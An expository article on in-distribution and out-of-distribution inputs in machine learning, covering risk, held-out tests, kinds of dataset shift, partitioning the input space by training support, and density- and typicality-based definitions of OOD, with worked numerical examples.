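# In-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs as regions of the input space

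## Learning a function from examples

In machine learning, an input is *in-distribution* if the process that generated the training examples could also have produced it, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if that process could not have. This is the simplest of several definitions, which do not all agree. The distinction matters because people fit a function on some inputs, test it on similar ones, and then use it on inputs that may be unlike both. For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic program that its maker fitted on another hospital's patients.

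The usual way to learn a function from examples is *supervised learning*. Someone collects inputs with their correct outputs, and a learning method turns that collection into a function. The function should also give correct outputs for inputs outside the collection.

### A price from a floor area

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) introduces the subject with the problem of predicting a house's sale price from its floor area and age, given records of past sales. If we leave out the age, each input is a single number, the area in square feet.

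The *input space* is the set of all inputs the function can take. Here it is all positive numbers, including areas that no house has ever had. The *output space* is the set of values the function can return, together with a measure of how far apart any two of them are. For prices, this measure can be the difference in dollars.

The *target function* is the rule that gives the correct output for each input. It is unknown, so it has to be learned. Calling it a rule is an idealisation, since two houses of 1,500 square feet rarely sell for the same amount. The usual solution is to define the target as the average price at each area and treat deviations from that average as noise. For problems with two classes, *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory* (Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi) defines the target as the function that errs least often, which picks the more probable class at each input.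 Even that function makes some mistakes when the data are noisy.

The *learned function* is the rule that the learning method returns once it has the labelled examples (a *label* is just the correct output attached to an input). The inputs among those examples make up the *training sample*. The method does not search through every conceivable function. It searches a *hypothesis class*, a set of candidates that somebody chose beforehand, and in the simplest version of the house problem the candidates are straight lines:

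price = w · area + b

Learning then means choosing two numbers, w and b. The number b is the predicted price of a house with no floor area, and the textbook includes it only because every candidate line would otherwise have to pass through the origin. A line has a value for every floor area, so the learned function returns a price for 0 square feet and for 50,000, whether or not anyone ever sold a house of either size.

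*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses an example about papayas to explain why the class of candidate functions should be restricted. A newcomer to an island has tasted a few papayas and wants to predict from colour and softness whether others will be tasty. One possible predictor returns the recorded verdict for any fruit that matches one already tasted, and "not tasty" for every other fruit. It makes no mistakes on the training sample, but half of all papayas in the example are tasty, so it is wrong half the time on new fruit. If the class contains such look-up tables, the method has no basis for choosing a better predictor. Restricting the class provides a basis, but it requires an assumption about what the answer looks like, and that assumption has to come from somewhere other than the data.

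A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, and it equals zero when the prediction matches the correct output. Most people use the squared difference for prices. For classes, the common choice is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

### Where the examples come from

A *probability distribution* over inputs assigns each region of the input space a number between 0 and 1, the chance that the next input falls there. Suppose all the sales records come from one town, which has houses of every size from 600 to 3,000 square feet, most of them near 1,500. The distribution puts a lot of probability around 1,500, a little near 3,000 and none around 5,000.

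The *support* of a distribution is the region in which it can produce inputs. If the possible inputs are finite or countable, the support is the set of inputs with positive probability. That definition fails for a continuous quantity like floor area, because the probability that a house measures exactly 1,500 square feet, or any other exact value, is zero. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) gives a general definition, in which a point belongs to the support if every open region around it, however small, has positive probability. For the town, the support is the whole interval from 600 to 3,000 square feet. A house of 2,950 square feet lies inside it even if such houses are rare and none appears in the records. The boundaries of the training sample and the support divide the input space into three regions.

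With a distribution in hand, one can average the loss. The *risk* of a function h is its average loss over a stated distribution P of inputs and outputs:

R_P(h) = E[ loss(h(x), y) ], where (x, y) comes from P

For 0-or-1 loss, this is the probability of a wrong answer. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write the risk with two subscripts, one for the distribution of inputs and one for the labelling rule, and omit both when the context makes them clear. That is harmless with only one distribution, but once there is a second, the subscript P is needed because "the error of the model" could mean the error on either one.

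Most of the theory also assumes that the examples are independent draws from a single distribution (*i.i.d.*, for "independent and identically distributed"). Bousquet and colleagues explain that independence makes each new example as informative as possible, and that a single distribution means the examples all give information about the same thing. House sales violate both conditions, because one sale on a street influences the next and the market changes over time. Rosasco, in *Statistical Learning Theory*, a set of course slides, says that the assumption is "hardly ever satisfied" but that the model has proved useful anyway. He also notes that theorists can relax independence and keep the framework more or less intact, but need a substantially different one if they give up the single distribution.

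### What a held-out test measures

The risk is an average over a distribution that nobody can see in full, so people estimate it with a *held-out test*. They keep some labelled examples out of training, then average the learned function's loss on them.

The function h is fixed before the test, and each test example is a fresh draw from P, so the expected loss on each example is R_P(h), by the definition of risk. The average of n such losses has the same expectation, so it is an unbiased estimate of R_P(h), and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 0-or-1 loss, the standard deviation of the estimate is at most √(0.25/n). *Dive into Deep Learning* calculates that about 2,500 examples bring one standard deviation down to 0.01, and about 10,000 bring two standard deviations down to 0.01.

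Those figures lean on an approximation that becomes exact only as n grows without limit. Hoeffding's inequality holds at every n. For losses between 0 and 1, the chance that the estimate misses the risk by more than ε is at most

2 · exp(−2nε²)

One therefore needs about 18,400 examples to be 95% sure that the estimate is within 0.01 of the true value in either direction. The textbook's figure of 15,000 comes from the one-sided version, which guards against errors in only one direction. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the input space or the complexity of h, so the test works equally well for a straight line and for a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers.

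It does require that nobody picked h by looking at the test examples. The training sample fails this condition because the method chose h for doing well on it. Bousquet and colleagues give the extreme case, a function that agrees with every training label and returns the opposite of the correct answer everywhere else. Its average loss on the training sample is zero, but its risk can be as high as 1. Reuse can also make a test set less reliable. If a team tries twenty classifiers on the same test set, one may well score better than its risk warrants, and if the team uses those scores to design the next model, the test examples no longer meet the condition for that model.

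The argument uses P in only one step, which assumes that each test example is a fresh draw from P. If the function will be used on inputs from another distribution Q, that step fails because the test examples were not drawn from Q. The estimate is still a good estimate of R_P(h), but the quantity needed is now the risk under Q.

How bad this is depends on how Q distributes probability over the inputs. Suppose a learned function is off by $10,000 on every house below 2,000 square feet and by $60,000 on every larger one, and the loss is the size of the error in dollars. In a town where nine houses in ten are small, the risk is $15,000. In a town where half are small, it is $35,000, although the error on each house is the same as before. Someone who knew the new proportions could have calculated the second figure from the first town's test, but only if the test losses had been kept separate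 for small and large houses.

Outside the support there are no test losses to reweight. Suppose a house in the first town costs exactly $50,000 plus $200 per square foot, and the learned function is this same line, so the test loss is zero. Beyond 3,000 square feet, the target function might continue along the line, or each further square foot might add only $50. For a house of 5,000 square feet, the learned function returns $1,050,000, which is correct under the first rule and $300,000 too high under the second. The town's training and test records are the same in both cases, so more records from the same town would not show which rule holds.

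*Dive into Deep Learning* describes a company that had this problem with a roadside detector for self-driving cars. The company added images from a game engine to its training data, and the detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed disastrously in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had come to depend on it. The book doesn't name the company or give any figures, so the story is more an illustration than evidence, but the mechanism is clear enough. The test was a sound measure of risk only on rendered roads.

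### Three ways for a distribution to change

Write p(x, y) for the distribution of inputs and outputs behind the training examples, and q(x, y) for the distribution in use. Any case in which the two differ is a *dataset shift*, a name that Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, took over from an earlier book and recommended as the standard term, because researchers were using half a dozen others for the same thing. To sort the cases, researchers split the joint distribution into factors. There are two ways to do it:

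p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) describes how likely each output is for a given input. Similarly, p(y) describes how often each output occurs, and p(x|y) describes how likely each input is for a given output. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

In *covariate shift*, inputs occur with new frequencies while the correct output for each input stays the same, so p(x) ≠ q(x) and p(y|x) = q(y|x). (Statisticians call the inputs covariates.) For example, a classifier may be fitted on photographs of cats and dogs and then used on cartoons of them.

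In *label shift*, the frequencies of the outputs change (p(y) ≠ q(y)), but the distribution of inputs for each output stays the same (p(x|y) = q(x|y)). During an epidemic, for example, more patients have the disease, but its symptoms don't change.

In *concept shift*, the correct output for a given input changes, so p(y|x) ≠ q(y|x). For example, the same fizzy drink has different names in different parts of the United States, and the same house has a different price ten years later.

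These definitions overlap, because label shift usually changes p(y|x) as well. In a numerical example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, two classes are equally common in training, and their inputs form two bell curves of equal width, centred at −2 and 2. In use, the second class makes up 70% of cases and the curves do not change. The curves have equal height at x = 0, so the probability of the second class there depends only on the class frequencies and rises from 0.5 to 0.7. A loose reading of "p(y|x) changes" therefore includes label shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues separate the kinds of shift by the direction of causation. They reserve covariate shift for problems in which the input causes the label, and label shift for problems in which the label causes the input. When the input causes the label, they count a change as concept shift only if p(x) stays fixed. *Binary Quantification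 and Dataset Shift* (2023) is less strict and admits cases of concept shift in which p(x) also changes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also found a paper that defined covariate shift as a change in p(y|x), nearly the reverse of the usual meaning.

Concept shift is the hardest of the three to defend against, and in its pure form nobody can detect it without new labels. For example, from tomorrow every cat might count as a dog and every dog as a cat, so that q(y|x) = 1 − p(y|x), while the pictures stay the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* concludes more generally that learning a classifier that holds up under the change is impossible without some assumption about how the two distributions relate.

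Covariate shift leaves the correct answers unchanged, so that p(y|x) = q(y|x). Inside the support of the training distribution, this often makes the shift benign, and one can at least check that the equation holds. Chen and Xia point out that the training distribution determines p(y|x) only where it puts probability, and that on inputs outside its support p(y|x) could be anything without altering the distribution. Assuming that a single target function covers the whole input space gives the equation a meaning on those inputs, but no amount of training data can test that assumption.

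*Dive into Deep Learning* recounts advice given to a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Samples from healthy older men were harder to get than samples from patients, so the company used blood from university students as its healthy examples. The advisers told the founders that a classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else besides the disease. A held-out test on more students and patients would have confirmed this. But the blood test was also meant for healthy men of seventy, and the company had no samples from any of them, so the held-out result would not have shown how well the classifier worked on that part of the input space.

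## One function described over disjoint regions

The input space divides into three disjoint regions. S is the training sample, which contains the students and patients whose blood the company tested. T is the rest of the training distribution's support, which contains the others like them whom it could have tested. O is everything outside the support, including the healthy men of seventy. S and T together form the in-distribution region, and O is the shifted region.

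Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 99, and each has a correct label, 0 or 1. The training distribution is uniform over the numbers from 0 to 49, and the learner has seen 20 of them with their labels. Then S contains those 20 numbers, T contains the other 30 numbers below 50, and O contains the numbers from 50 to 99.

The sample doesn't show where the boundary between T and O lies. If the largest number seen is 48, nothing in the sample shows that 49 could have been drawn and 50 could not. The difference emerges only with more sampling. After 200 independent draws, fewer than one of the numbers below 50 is unseen on average, but all 50 numbers in O remain unseen however many draws follow.

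### Restrictions and extensions

A *restriction* of a function is the same function considered on only one region of its inputs. A function on the integers 0 to 99 can be written as a table with 100 rows, and its restrictions to S, T and O are the 20, 30 and 50 rows for those inputs, which together make up the whole table. Any choice of outputs for S can be combined with any choices for T and O to form a function, because the regions share no inputs and so the choices can't conflict. An *extension* of a restriction is a function that matches it on its region and also has values elsewhere.

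The training labels directly constrain only the function's values on S. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) calculate that with n inputs, k possible outputs and m observed inputs, exactly k^(n−m) functions agree with the observations. In the example this is 2^80, or about 1.2 × 10^24. There are about a billion ways to label T, and each can be combined with about 10^15 ways to label O. At any unseen input, half of the 2^80 functions return 0 and half return 1. This holds for 73, which is in O, and also for 31 if it is in T.

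Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a small example of the counting that impossibility results about learning start from. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Someone who has tasted six kinds can label the other two as tasty or not in four ways. Whatever classifier this person chooses, it gets both remaining kinds right under one of the four labellings, one of them right under two, and neither right under the last.

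A hypothesis class excludes most of the extensions, but how far it determines the function outside the support depends on the labels as well as on the class. Threshold functions, for example, return 0 below some cut-off and 1 from the cut-off upwards, and there are 101 of them on the numbers from 0 to 99. If 12 is the largest number seen with label 0 and 15 is the smallest seen with label 1, the cut-off must be 13, 14 or 15. Only three of the 2^80 extensions are then in the class, and all three return 1 everywhere on O. If instead all 20 labels were 0 and the largest number seen was 48, then 52 cut-offs would fit, and the functions would range from 1 on all of O to 0 on all of O.

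Two classes of the same size can also lead to different extensions. In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, the inputs and outputs are the numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps around at 19 as a clock does at 12. The learner has seen the inputs 4, 8 and 11, and each correct output equaled its input. Among the 361 functions of the form ax + b, only f(x) = x fits, and it returns 0 for the input 0. Among the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, exactly one also fits, but it returns 9 for the input 0.

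The cubic class looks rigged because Ebtekar and colleagues built it from the observations, as they admit. But they point out that the two cases are formally symmetric for anyone who doesn't already prefer straight lines, since the class of lines is the bad choice if the target is the cubic.

### Error region by region

Because every input lies in exactly one region, the risk of a learned function h under any distribution Q splits into three terms:

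R_Q(h) = Q(S) · e_S + Q(T) · e_T + Q(O) · e_O

Q(S) is the probability that Q produces an input in S, and e_S is the average loss on the inputs that Q produces there. The other terms are defined the same way.

Suppose h has an error of 0% on S, 2% on T and 40% on O. One mistake among the 30 equally likely inputs in T would be an error of 3.3%, so the 2% has to be an average over repeated runs of a training method that involves chance. For example, three runs in five might get one input in T wrong, while the other runs get none wrong. The 40% on O corresponds to 20 mistakes in 50.

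The training distribution gives S a weight of 0.4, T a weight of 0.6 and O no weight at all, so the in-distribution error is

0.4 × 0% + 0.6 × 2% + 0 × 40% = 1.2%

The last term would be zero even if h got every input in O wrong.

Now suppose 10% of the inputs in use come from O, and the rest are spread over 0 to 49 as before. The error becomes

0.36 × 0% + 0.54 × 2% + 0.10 × 40% = 5.08%

A tenth of the inputs now accounts for almost four-fifths of the errors. More generally, if a share q of the inputs comes from O, the error is 1.2% + q × 38.8%, so a share of about 3% doubles the error from 1.2%. The calculation needs q and the error on O, and neither is available from the training sample or from a held-out test on the training distribution.

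The sample gives some information about the weight of T. *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, by Roos, Grünwald and colleagues, defines the *sample coverage* as the probability that a new draw repeats an input from the training sample, and the *missing mass* as the remaining probability. Here the sample coverage is 0.4 and the missing mass is 0.6. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the missing mass in the same way and relates it to the Good–Turing estimator, which is the fraction of draws whose value came up exactly once.

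Collecting 20 different numbers from 50 takes about 25 draws on average. If 16 numbers came up once, three came up twice and one came up three times, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 16/25, or 0.64, which is close to the true 0.6. The inputs in O are also missing from the sample, but they add nothing to the missing mass because the training distribution gives them no probability. The estimate is therefore of the weight of T, and the size of O doesn't affect it.

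Roos and colleagues also distinguish the error over all draws from the *off-training-set error*, the error on draws that are not in the sample. In the example these are 1.2% and 2%. They prove that the off-training-set error exceeds the overall error by at most

coverage / (1 − coverage) × overall error

which here is (0.4 / 0.6) × 1.2% = 0.8%. That is exactly the gap, because h makes no mistakes on S. All of its in-distribution errors fall in T, so dividing 1.2% by the weight of T gives 2%. Mistakes on S would make the gap smaller. "Off the training set" may sound as if it included O, but both errors are averages over the training distribution, so neither depends on what h does there.

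### Cases that strain the partition

The example has few inputs, fixed labels and a sharp boundary, but real problems often lack all of these. In a continuous space, for instance, S has probability zero because each exact floor area has probability zero. The term for S then drops out of the risk, however well h does there, and T has all the in-distribution weight. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, the off-training-set error then equals the overall error.

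Large finite spaces come close to this. If each input is a list of m yes-or-no features and all lists are equally likely, the two errors differ in expectation by at most n/2^m for n training examples. With 40 features and a million examples, this bound is about one in a million. In problems of this size, S matters almost entirely because h was learned from it, since h will rarely be used on inputs in S.

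Continuous measurements can still repeat, because people round them or cut them off at a maximum. Roos and colleagues counted repeated inputs in 17 public data sets and used the counts to bound the coverage. They reasoned that if a small set of inputs had most of the probability, a long sample would contain many repeats, so a sample with few repeats probably has low coverage. A data set on abalones had no repeats among 4,177 examples, so at 95% confidence the two errors differ by at most 3.8 percentage points, whatever function the learner returns. One of the breast cancer data sets had 236 repeats among 699 examples, and its bound is 100 points, the largest difference possible.

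Repeats also put the same input into both the training data and the test data. In the example, 40% of held-out draws land on a number the learner has already seen. These test records belong to S even though they are new, because the partition sorts inputs rather than records. The measured error is about 1.2% if they are kept and about 2% if they are deleted. The lower figure is right for a user whose inputs repeat as they did in training, and the higher one for someone who wants to know how h does on in-distribution inputs it wasn't trained on. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that David Wolpert, who proved the original no-free-lunch theorems, considers the error on unseen inputs the more natural measure, while most learning theory uses the error that includes seen inputs.

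Noisy labels cause a different difficulty, because a perfect fit to the training records doesn't make e_S zero. Suppose the number 17 has label 1 on 70% of occasions, but its one training record has label 0. A function that outputs 0 for 17 matches the record but will be wrong on 70% of later occurrences, compared with 30% for a function that outputs 1. If 17 appears twice in the training records with different labels, no function can match both.

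When labels are noisy, the full target is the conditional distribution p(y|x), which gives the probability of label 1 for each input. The regions are sets of inputs, so we can restrict p(y|x) to S, T and O as we would a function. The count of 2^80 no longer applies, because each of the 100 probabilities can be anything from 0 to 1, and the sample gives some evidence about 20 of them without determining any of them exactly. Taking the more probable label at each input turns the target back into a function from inputs to labels.

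The partition also misses some shifts. If all the inputs in use come from 0 to 49 but 90% of them fall in T, the error rises from 1.2% to 1.8% even though no input comes from O. This case would count as "out of distribution" under the common definition, which covers any difference in distribution. *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, by Farquhar and Gal, criticises that definition as a source of confusion.

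### Letting the evaluation distribution differ

The weighted sum works for any Q, but most learning theory allows only one distribution. In *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*, Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021) propose dropping that restriction from the definition of a learning problem.

They begin with the goal and leave the data for later. The goal consists of a set of inputs, a set of outputs, a set of allowed functions, a risk, and an *evaluation distribution* over pairs of inputs and correct outputs. The training data then come from a distribution of their own. A learner turns a data set into a function h, and its error is the risk of h under the evaluation distribution, averaged over the data sets that the learner might have received:

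error = E_data [ R_eval(h) ]

Classical theory assumes that the training examples come from the evaluation distribution. Geisa and colleagues assume no relation between the training and evaluation distributions, so in-distribution learning is the special case in which they match. Their general version also allows several data sets and several tasks. Each task has its own evaluation distribution and a weight for its importance, and the aim is to make the weighted sum of the errors small.

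Their terms can confuse readers. They call data from the evaluation distribution "in-distribution" and all other data "out-of-distribution". In the example, if the goal is to do well on 50 to 99, they would call the training numbers out-of-distribution.

Geisa and colleagues measure whether extra data helped by dividing a learner's error without the extra data by its error with it, a ratio they call *learning efficiency*. A ratio above 1 means the learner learned from the extra data, and a ratio below 1 means it forgot. Both errors are averages over the whole evaluation distribution, and Geisa and colleagues point out that a learner can therefore improve on one region, get worse on a disjoint one, and count as having forgotten overall.

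Suppose that, in the 0-to-99 example, a team adds labelled examples from O to the training data, and the error on O falls from 40% to 10% while the error on 0 to 49 rises from 1.2% to 3%. If 10% of the inputs in use come from O, the total error falls from 5.08% to 3.7%, and the learning efficiency is about 1.4. If only 1% come from O, the total error rises from about 1.6% to about 3.1%, and the efficiency is about 0.5. The functions are the same in both cases, so whether the learner counts as having learned or forgotten depends on the evaluation distribution.

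*Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error* (2019) argues that a setting in which the training and test distributions do not overlap has limited relevance to machine learning. This is a fair criticism of theorems that require complete separation, but it doesn't apply to the 10% case above, in which most of the inputs in use are familiar and most of the errors still come from O. Geisa and colleagues' definition includes this kind of partial overlap.

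The definition doesn't make such problems any easier, however. The researchers remark in passing that the problem can be solved only if the two distributions are related, but the definition doesn't specify how. In classical theory, if a learner can always do slightly better than chance, some learner can get as close as one likes to the best possible result. The researchers prove that this doesn't always hold once the distributions may differ, because extra data can be enough for an improvement without being enough to get close to the best result.

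### Fit to a distribution and fit to a task

Suppose the task is to say whether a number is even. One function returns 1 for every even number and 0 for every odd number. A second function does the same below 50 but returns 0 for every number from 50 upwards. The two agree on S and T, so both score 100% on any test drawn from the training distribution, however large. On O, the first makes no mistakes and the second is wrong on half the inputs. A perfect score shows that a function fits the training distribution, but it is evidence about the task only to the extent that there are other reasons to expect the same rule to hold on O.

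*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about theoretical guarantees. Two predictors can fit the training data and have comparable bounds on in-distribution error, yet disagree on out-of-distribution inputs in ways the bounds don't reveal.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a toy data set of stars and moons in which at least three rules solve both the training set and a test set from the same distribution. The rules classify the objects by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position in the picture. A standard fully connected network learned to classify by position. People usually go by shape, so a test with the objects in new positions would distinguish the network's rule from theirs.

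The test inputs should therefore come from outside the training distribution but still belong to the task. If a model is supposed to explain what computer programs do and was trained only on Python programs, testing it on Java programs is more informative than testing it on more Python. But somebody has to decide whether Java belongs to the task, because the training data don't determine this, just as they don't determine whether the intended rule was "even" or "even and below 50". If the task were only to explain Python programs, failure on Java would not matter, and the test should use Python programs written in a very different style.

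A test outside the support also has its own distribution, and the same limit applies to it. For example, a function that labels even numbers correctly up to 69 and returns 0 from 70 upwards would pass a test on 60 to 69. Tuning the method against that test would spoil the test, as it would any held-out test.

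## Out of distribution defined by probability

In the example of the numbers from 0 to 99, those from 50 up are out of distribution because the training distribution gives them zero probability. Research on detecting unfamiliar inputs usually starts from a broader definition. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for detection methods, describes the aim as finding test samples that come from a different distribution than the training examples, and says the exact meaning of "distribution" depends on the application.

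### Any difference in distribution

Under this definition, it doesn't matter how much a distribution differs from the training distribution. Suppose the training distribution gives each number from 0 to 49 a probability of 0.02, and a second distribution is the same except that it gives 0 a probability of 0.021 and 1 a probability of 0.019. Every input drawn from the second distribution would be out of distribution, although no function's error rate could differ between the two by more than 0.1 percentage points. Inputs from a third distribution, uniform over the numbers from 50 to 99, would also be out of distribution, but a function that was perfect in training could be wrong on all of them.

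The definition also applies to distributions rather than to inputs. The first two distributions both produce the number 31, so 31 is in-distribution when it comes from one and out of distribution when it comes from the other. A detector that receives only the number can't determine which distribution produced it.

Some benchmarks include shifts of this kind on purpose. *WILDS*, a collection of data sets with real-world shifts, has a category called subpopulation shift, in which the training and test data cover the same groups in different proportions. One of its data sets consists of satellite images from several regions of the world. *WILDS* typically scores a model by its performance on the group where it does worst, which, unlike an average, doesn't depend on the groups' proportions.

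Farquhar and Gal object that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases. They replace the single definition with four kinds of OOD data, which come from transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. For a program that tells cats from dogs in photographs, plausible examples would be, in that order, the same photographs with added blur, photographs from another country, photographs of things other than cats and dogs, and computer-generated images.

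A blurred cat is still a cat, so the correct answer doesn't change. Neither of the two available answers is correct for a photograph of a bridge, so a good program should decline to choose one. Making the program less sensitive to blur may not help it handle bridges. Farquhar and Gal therefore give researchers a template for stating which shifts their work covers.

### Outside the support

If we reserve "out of distribution" for inputs outside the support, each input has a fixed status, and small changes in frequency inside the support no longer matter. This definition works for the numbers from 0 to 99, but it fails for distributions with long tails.

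Training inputs might come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and the inputs in use from one centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A normal density is positive everywhere, so no input lies outside the support of either distribution. Yet an input above 4 has a probability of about 0.00003 in training and 0.16 in use, so it is about 5,000 times as likely in use.

Suppose a learned function is right on every input up to 4 and wrong on every input above it. Its risk is about 0.003% under the training distribution and 16% in use. A held-out test of 10,000 examples from the training distribution would contain no input above 4 about 73% of the time, so the function would most likely get a perfect score. For testing, a probability of 0.00003 is nearly as bad as a probability of zero, even though inputs above 4 are still inside the support of the training distribution.

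Noise makes the problem common. If we treat pixel values as real numbers and a camera adds normally distributed noise to each of them, then every possible image has positive density, so the shifted region is empty no matter what the training images show.

One fix is to call an input OOD if it lies outside the smallest region that holds most of the probability. For the normal distribution centred on 0, the region with 99% of the probability runs from −2.58 to 2.58, and the region with 99.9% runs from −3.29 to 3.29. About 66% of the inputs from the second distribution fall outside the narrower region and about 39% outside the wider one. Somebody has to choose the percentage, and neither distribution gives a reason to prefer 99% or 99.9%.

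### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, use the support to measure how far two distributions differ, without sorting individual inputs. They assume that only some features of an input determine its correct label. For example, a picture of an aeroplane is labelled "airplane" whatever the plane's colour, and whether it is in the air or on the ground. A feature that doesn't determine the label, written z, can change between training and use in two ways. It can take values that occur in only one of the two distributions, or take the same values in both but occur with different labels.

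Let U be the set of unshared values, where p(z) · q(z) = 0, and let V be the set of shared values, where p(z) · q(z) ≠ 0. *Diversity shift* is an integral over the unshared values:

D_div = ½ ∫_U |p(z) − q(z)| dz

*Correlation shift* is an integral over the shared ones:

D_cor = ½ ∫_V √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root limits the contribution of values that are very rare in either distribution. The definitions assume that each label is as common in use as in training.

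Suppose z is uniform on [0, 2] in training and uniform on [1, 3] in use. Both densities equal ½ where they are positive. Only the first distribution produces values between 0 and 1, and only the second produces values between 2 and 3. Each of these stretches contributes an area of ½, so

D_div = ½ × (½ + ½) = 0.5

The interval from 1 to 2 belongs to V. If each value in it has the same labels in both distributions, the correlation shift is zero.

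Colored MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits in red and green, has the opposite profile. Colour is correlated with the label in training, and the correlation reverses in the test. Suppose half the digits are red, and that a red digit has label 1 in 90% of training cases and 10% of test cases, with the percentages swapped for green digits. For each colour, the differences between the training and test probabilities of the two labels add up to 1.6, and the square root is 0.5, so their product is 0.8. Replacing the integral with a sum over colours gives a correlation shift of ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. The diversity shift is zero because both colours appear in training and test. A classifier that relied only on colour would be right 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test.

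The two normal distributions both have positive density on the whole line, so U is empty and the diversity shift is zero, even though half the area between the two curves is 0.87, out of a maximum of 1. If the correct labels also match at every value, the correlation shift is zero too. Neither measure would then reflect the change that raised the risk from 0.003% to 16%.

In practice, however, Ye and colleagues' estimate of the diversity shift between the two normals would be positive, because it uses a cut-off. They train a network to tell the two data sets apart, estimate the density of its learned features in each data set, and put a feature value in U if the product of the two densities is *close* to zero. The size of the estimated shift would depend on the cut-off.

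*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) restates diversity shift as test data from a region of the input space that was absent from training. The restatement is simpler but not equivalent, because z is a feature rather than a whole input. Almost every test photograph is a new point in the input space, whereas a new value of z would be something like a drawing style that no training image had.

Despite these problems, the measures separate existing data sets fairly cleanly. Ye and colleagues found that most data sets had a lot of one kind of shift and little of the other. They also found some correlation shift between ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNet-V2, a later version that looks almost the same.

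They then compared 15 methods designed for OOD data with the plain method of minimising the average training loss. On four data sets with mostly diversity shift, the plain method averaged 70.5% accuracy and the best of the 15 averaged 71.1%. Only three of the 15 ranked above the plain method, and fewer than half beat it on both groups of data sets. Farquhar and Gal worry about this kind of limited progress.

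### Low density

Another way to deal with tails is to fit a model of the density p(x) to the training inputs and refuse to answer wherever the density is below some threshold. This proposal goes back to a 1994 paper by Bishop. For the normal distribution centred on 0, it rejects inputs far from 0. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, accept this as a test for outliers but deny that it can determine whether inputs come from another distribution. Inputs with many dimensions show why.

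Let each input be a list of 1,000 independent standard normal numbers. The density is proportional to exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the origin, so it is highest at the origin. But r² is the sum of the squares of these numbers, and each square has a mean of 1, so r² is usually close to 1,000. Samples therefore usually lie near a distance of √1000, or about 31.6, and about 95% lie between 30.2 and 33.0.

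The density at the origin is about 10^217 times the density at a typical sample, so any density threshold that accepts real samples also accepts a list of 1,000 zeros. Yet practically no sample comes near the origin, because the region around it has too little volume for its high density to matter. The probability of a region is its density integrated over its volume, and doubling the radius of a ball in 1,000 dimensions multiplies its volume by 2^1000.

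Zhang and Wischik give a simpler example in which each input is a single number. A perfect model of the standard normal distribution gives a higher average log density to inputs from a narrower normal distribution around 0 than to its own samples. If the narrower distribution has a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference is ½ × (1 − 0.01) = 0.495. With 1,000 such numbers per input, the difference is 495. The model's density is already exact, so a better model would not remove the difference.

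Density also depends on how we record the input. Suppose floor areas are uniformly distributed between 600 and 3,000 square feet, so every area in that range has the same density. If we record the logarithm of the area instead, the density becomes proportional to the area, and a house of 600 square feet has a fifth of the density of a house of 3,000. The houses and their probabilities haven't changed. The choice of scale can therefore change which areas have low density, but not which areas lie in the support.

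Photographs produce the same failure. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow is a *flow*, a model that turns images into noise by a reversible transformation and can therefore calculate a density for each image. They then tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood, the average was 3.386 for the training images, 3.464 for CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 for the house numbers.

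Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the average house-number image scores about 3,060 bits higher than the average training image, and each bit doubles the likelihood. The whole distribution of scores was higher, so a few odd images can't explain the difference. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect with a model trained on pictures of clothing, which gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood, and with two other types of model. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

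The likelihood in a flow has two parts, the density of the noise that the image turns into and a correction for how much the transformation stretches or shrinks space. The correction seemed at first to explain the result, but a version of Glow that applied the same correction to every image produced it too. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that images of house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10 because they have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 images and a smaller variance. The narrow normal distribution sits inside the wide one in the same way, so Zhang and Wischik do not find the result paradoxical.

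They recommend comparing an input's density under the training distribution with its density under a specific alternative. This works well for the two normal distributions, where an input of 4 has about 1,800 times as much density under the one centred on 3 than under the other. But the comparison requires an alternative, and in most applications nobody knows what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. Bishop's threshold amounts to using a constant density as the alternative.

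### Typicality

Nalisnick and co-workers made a second proposal in 2019, which Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, describe as a two-sided threshold on the likelihood. An input counts as *typical* if its likelihood is about as high as that of the training inputs, so a likelihood can be too high as well as too low. The score is

score(x) = | −log p(x) − H |

where H is the average of −log p over the training inputs, and a high score marks an input as OOD.

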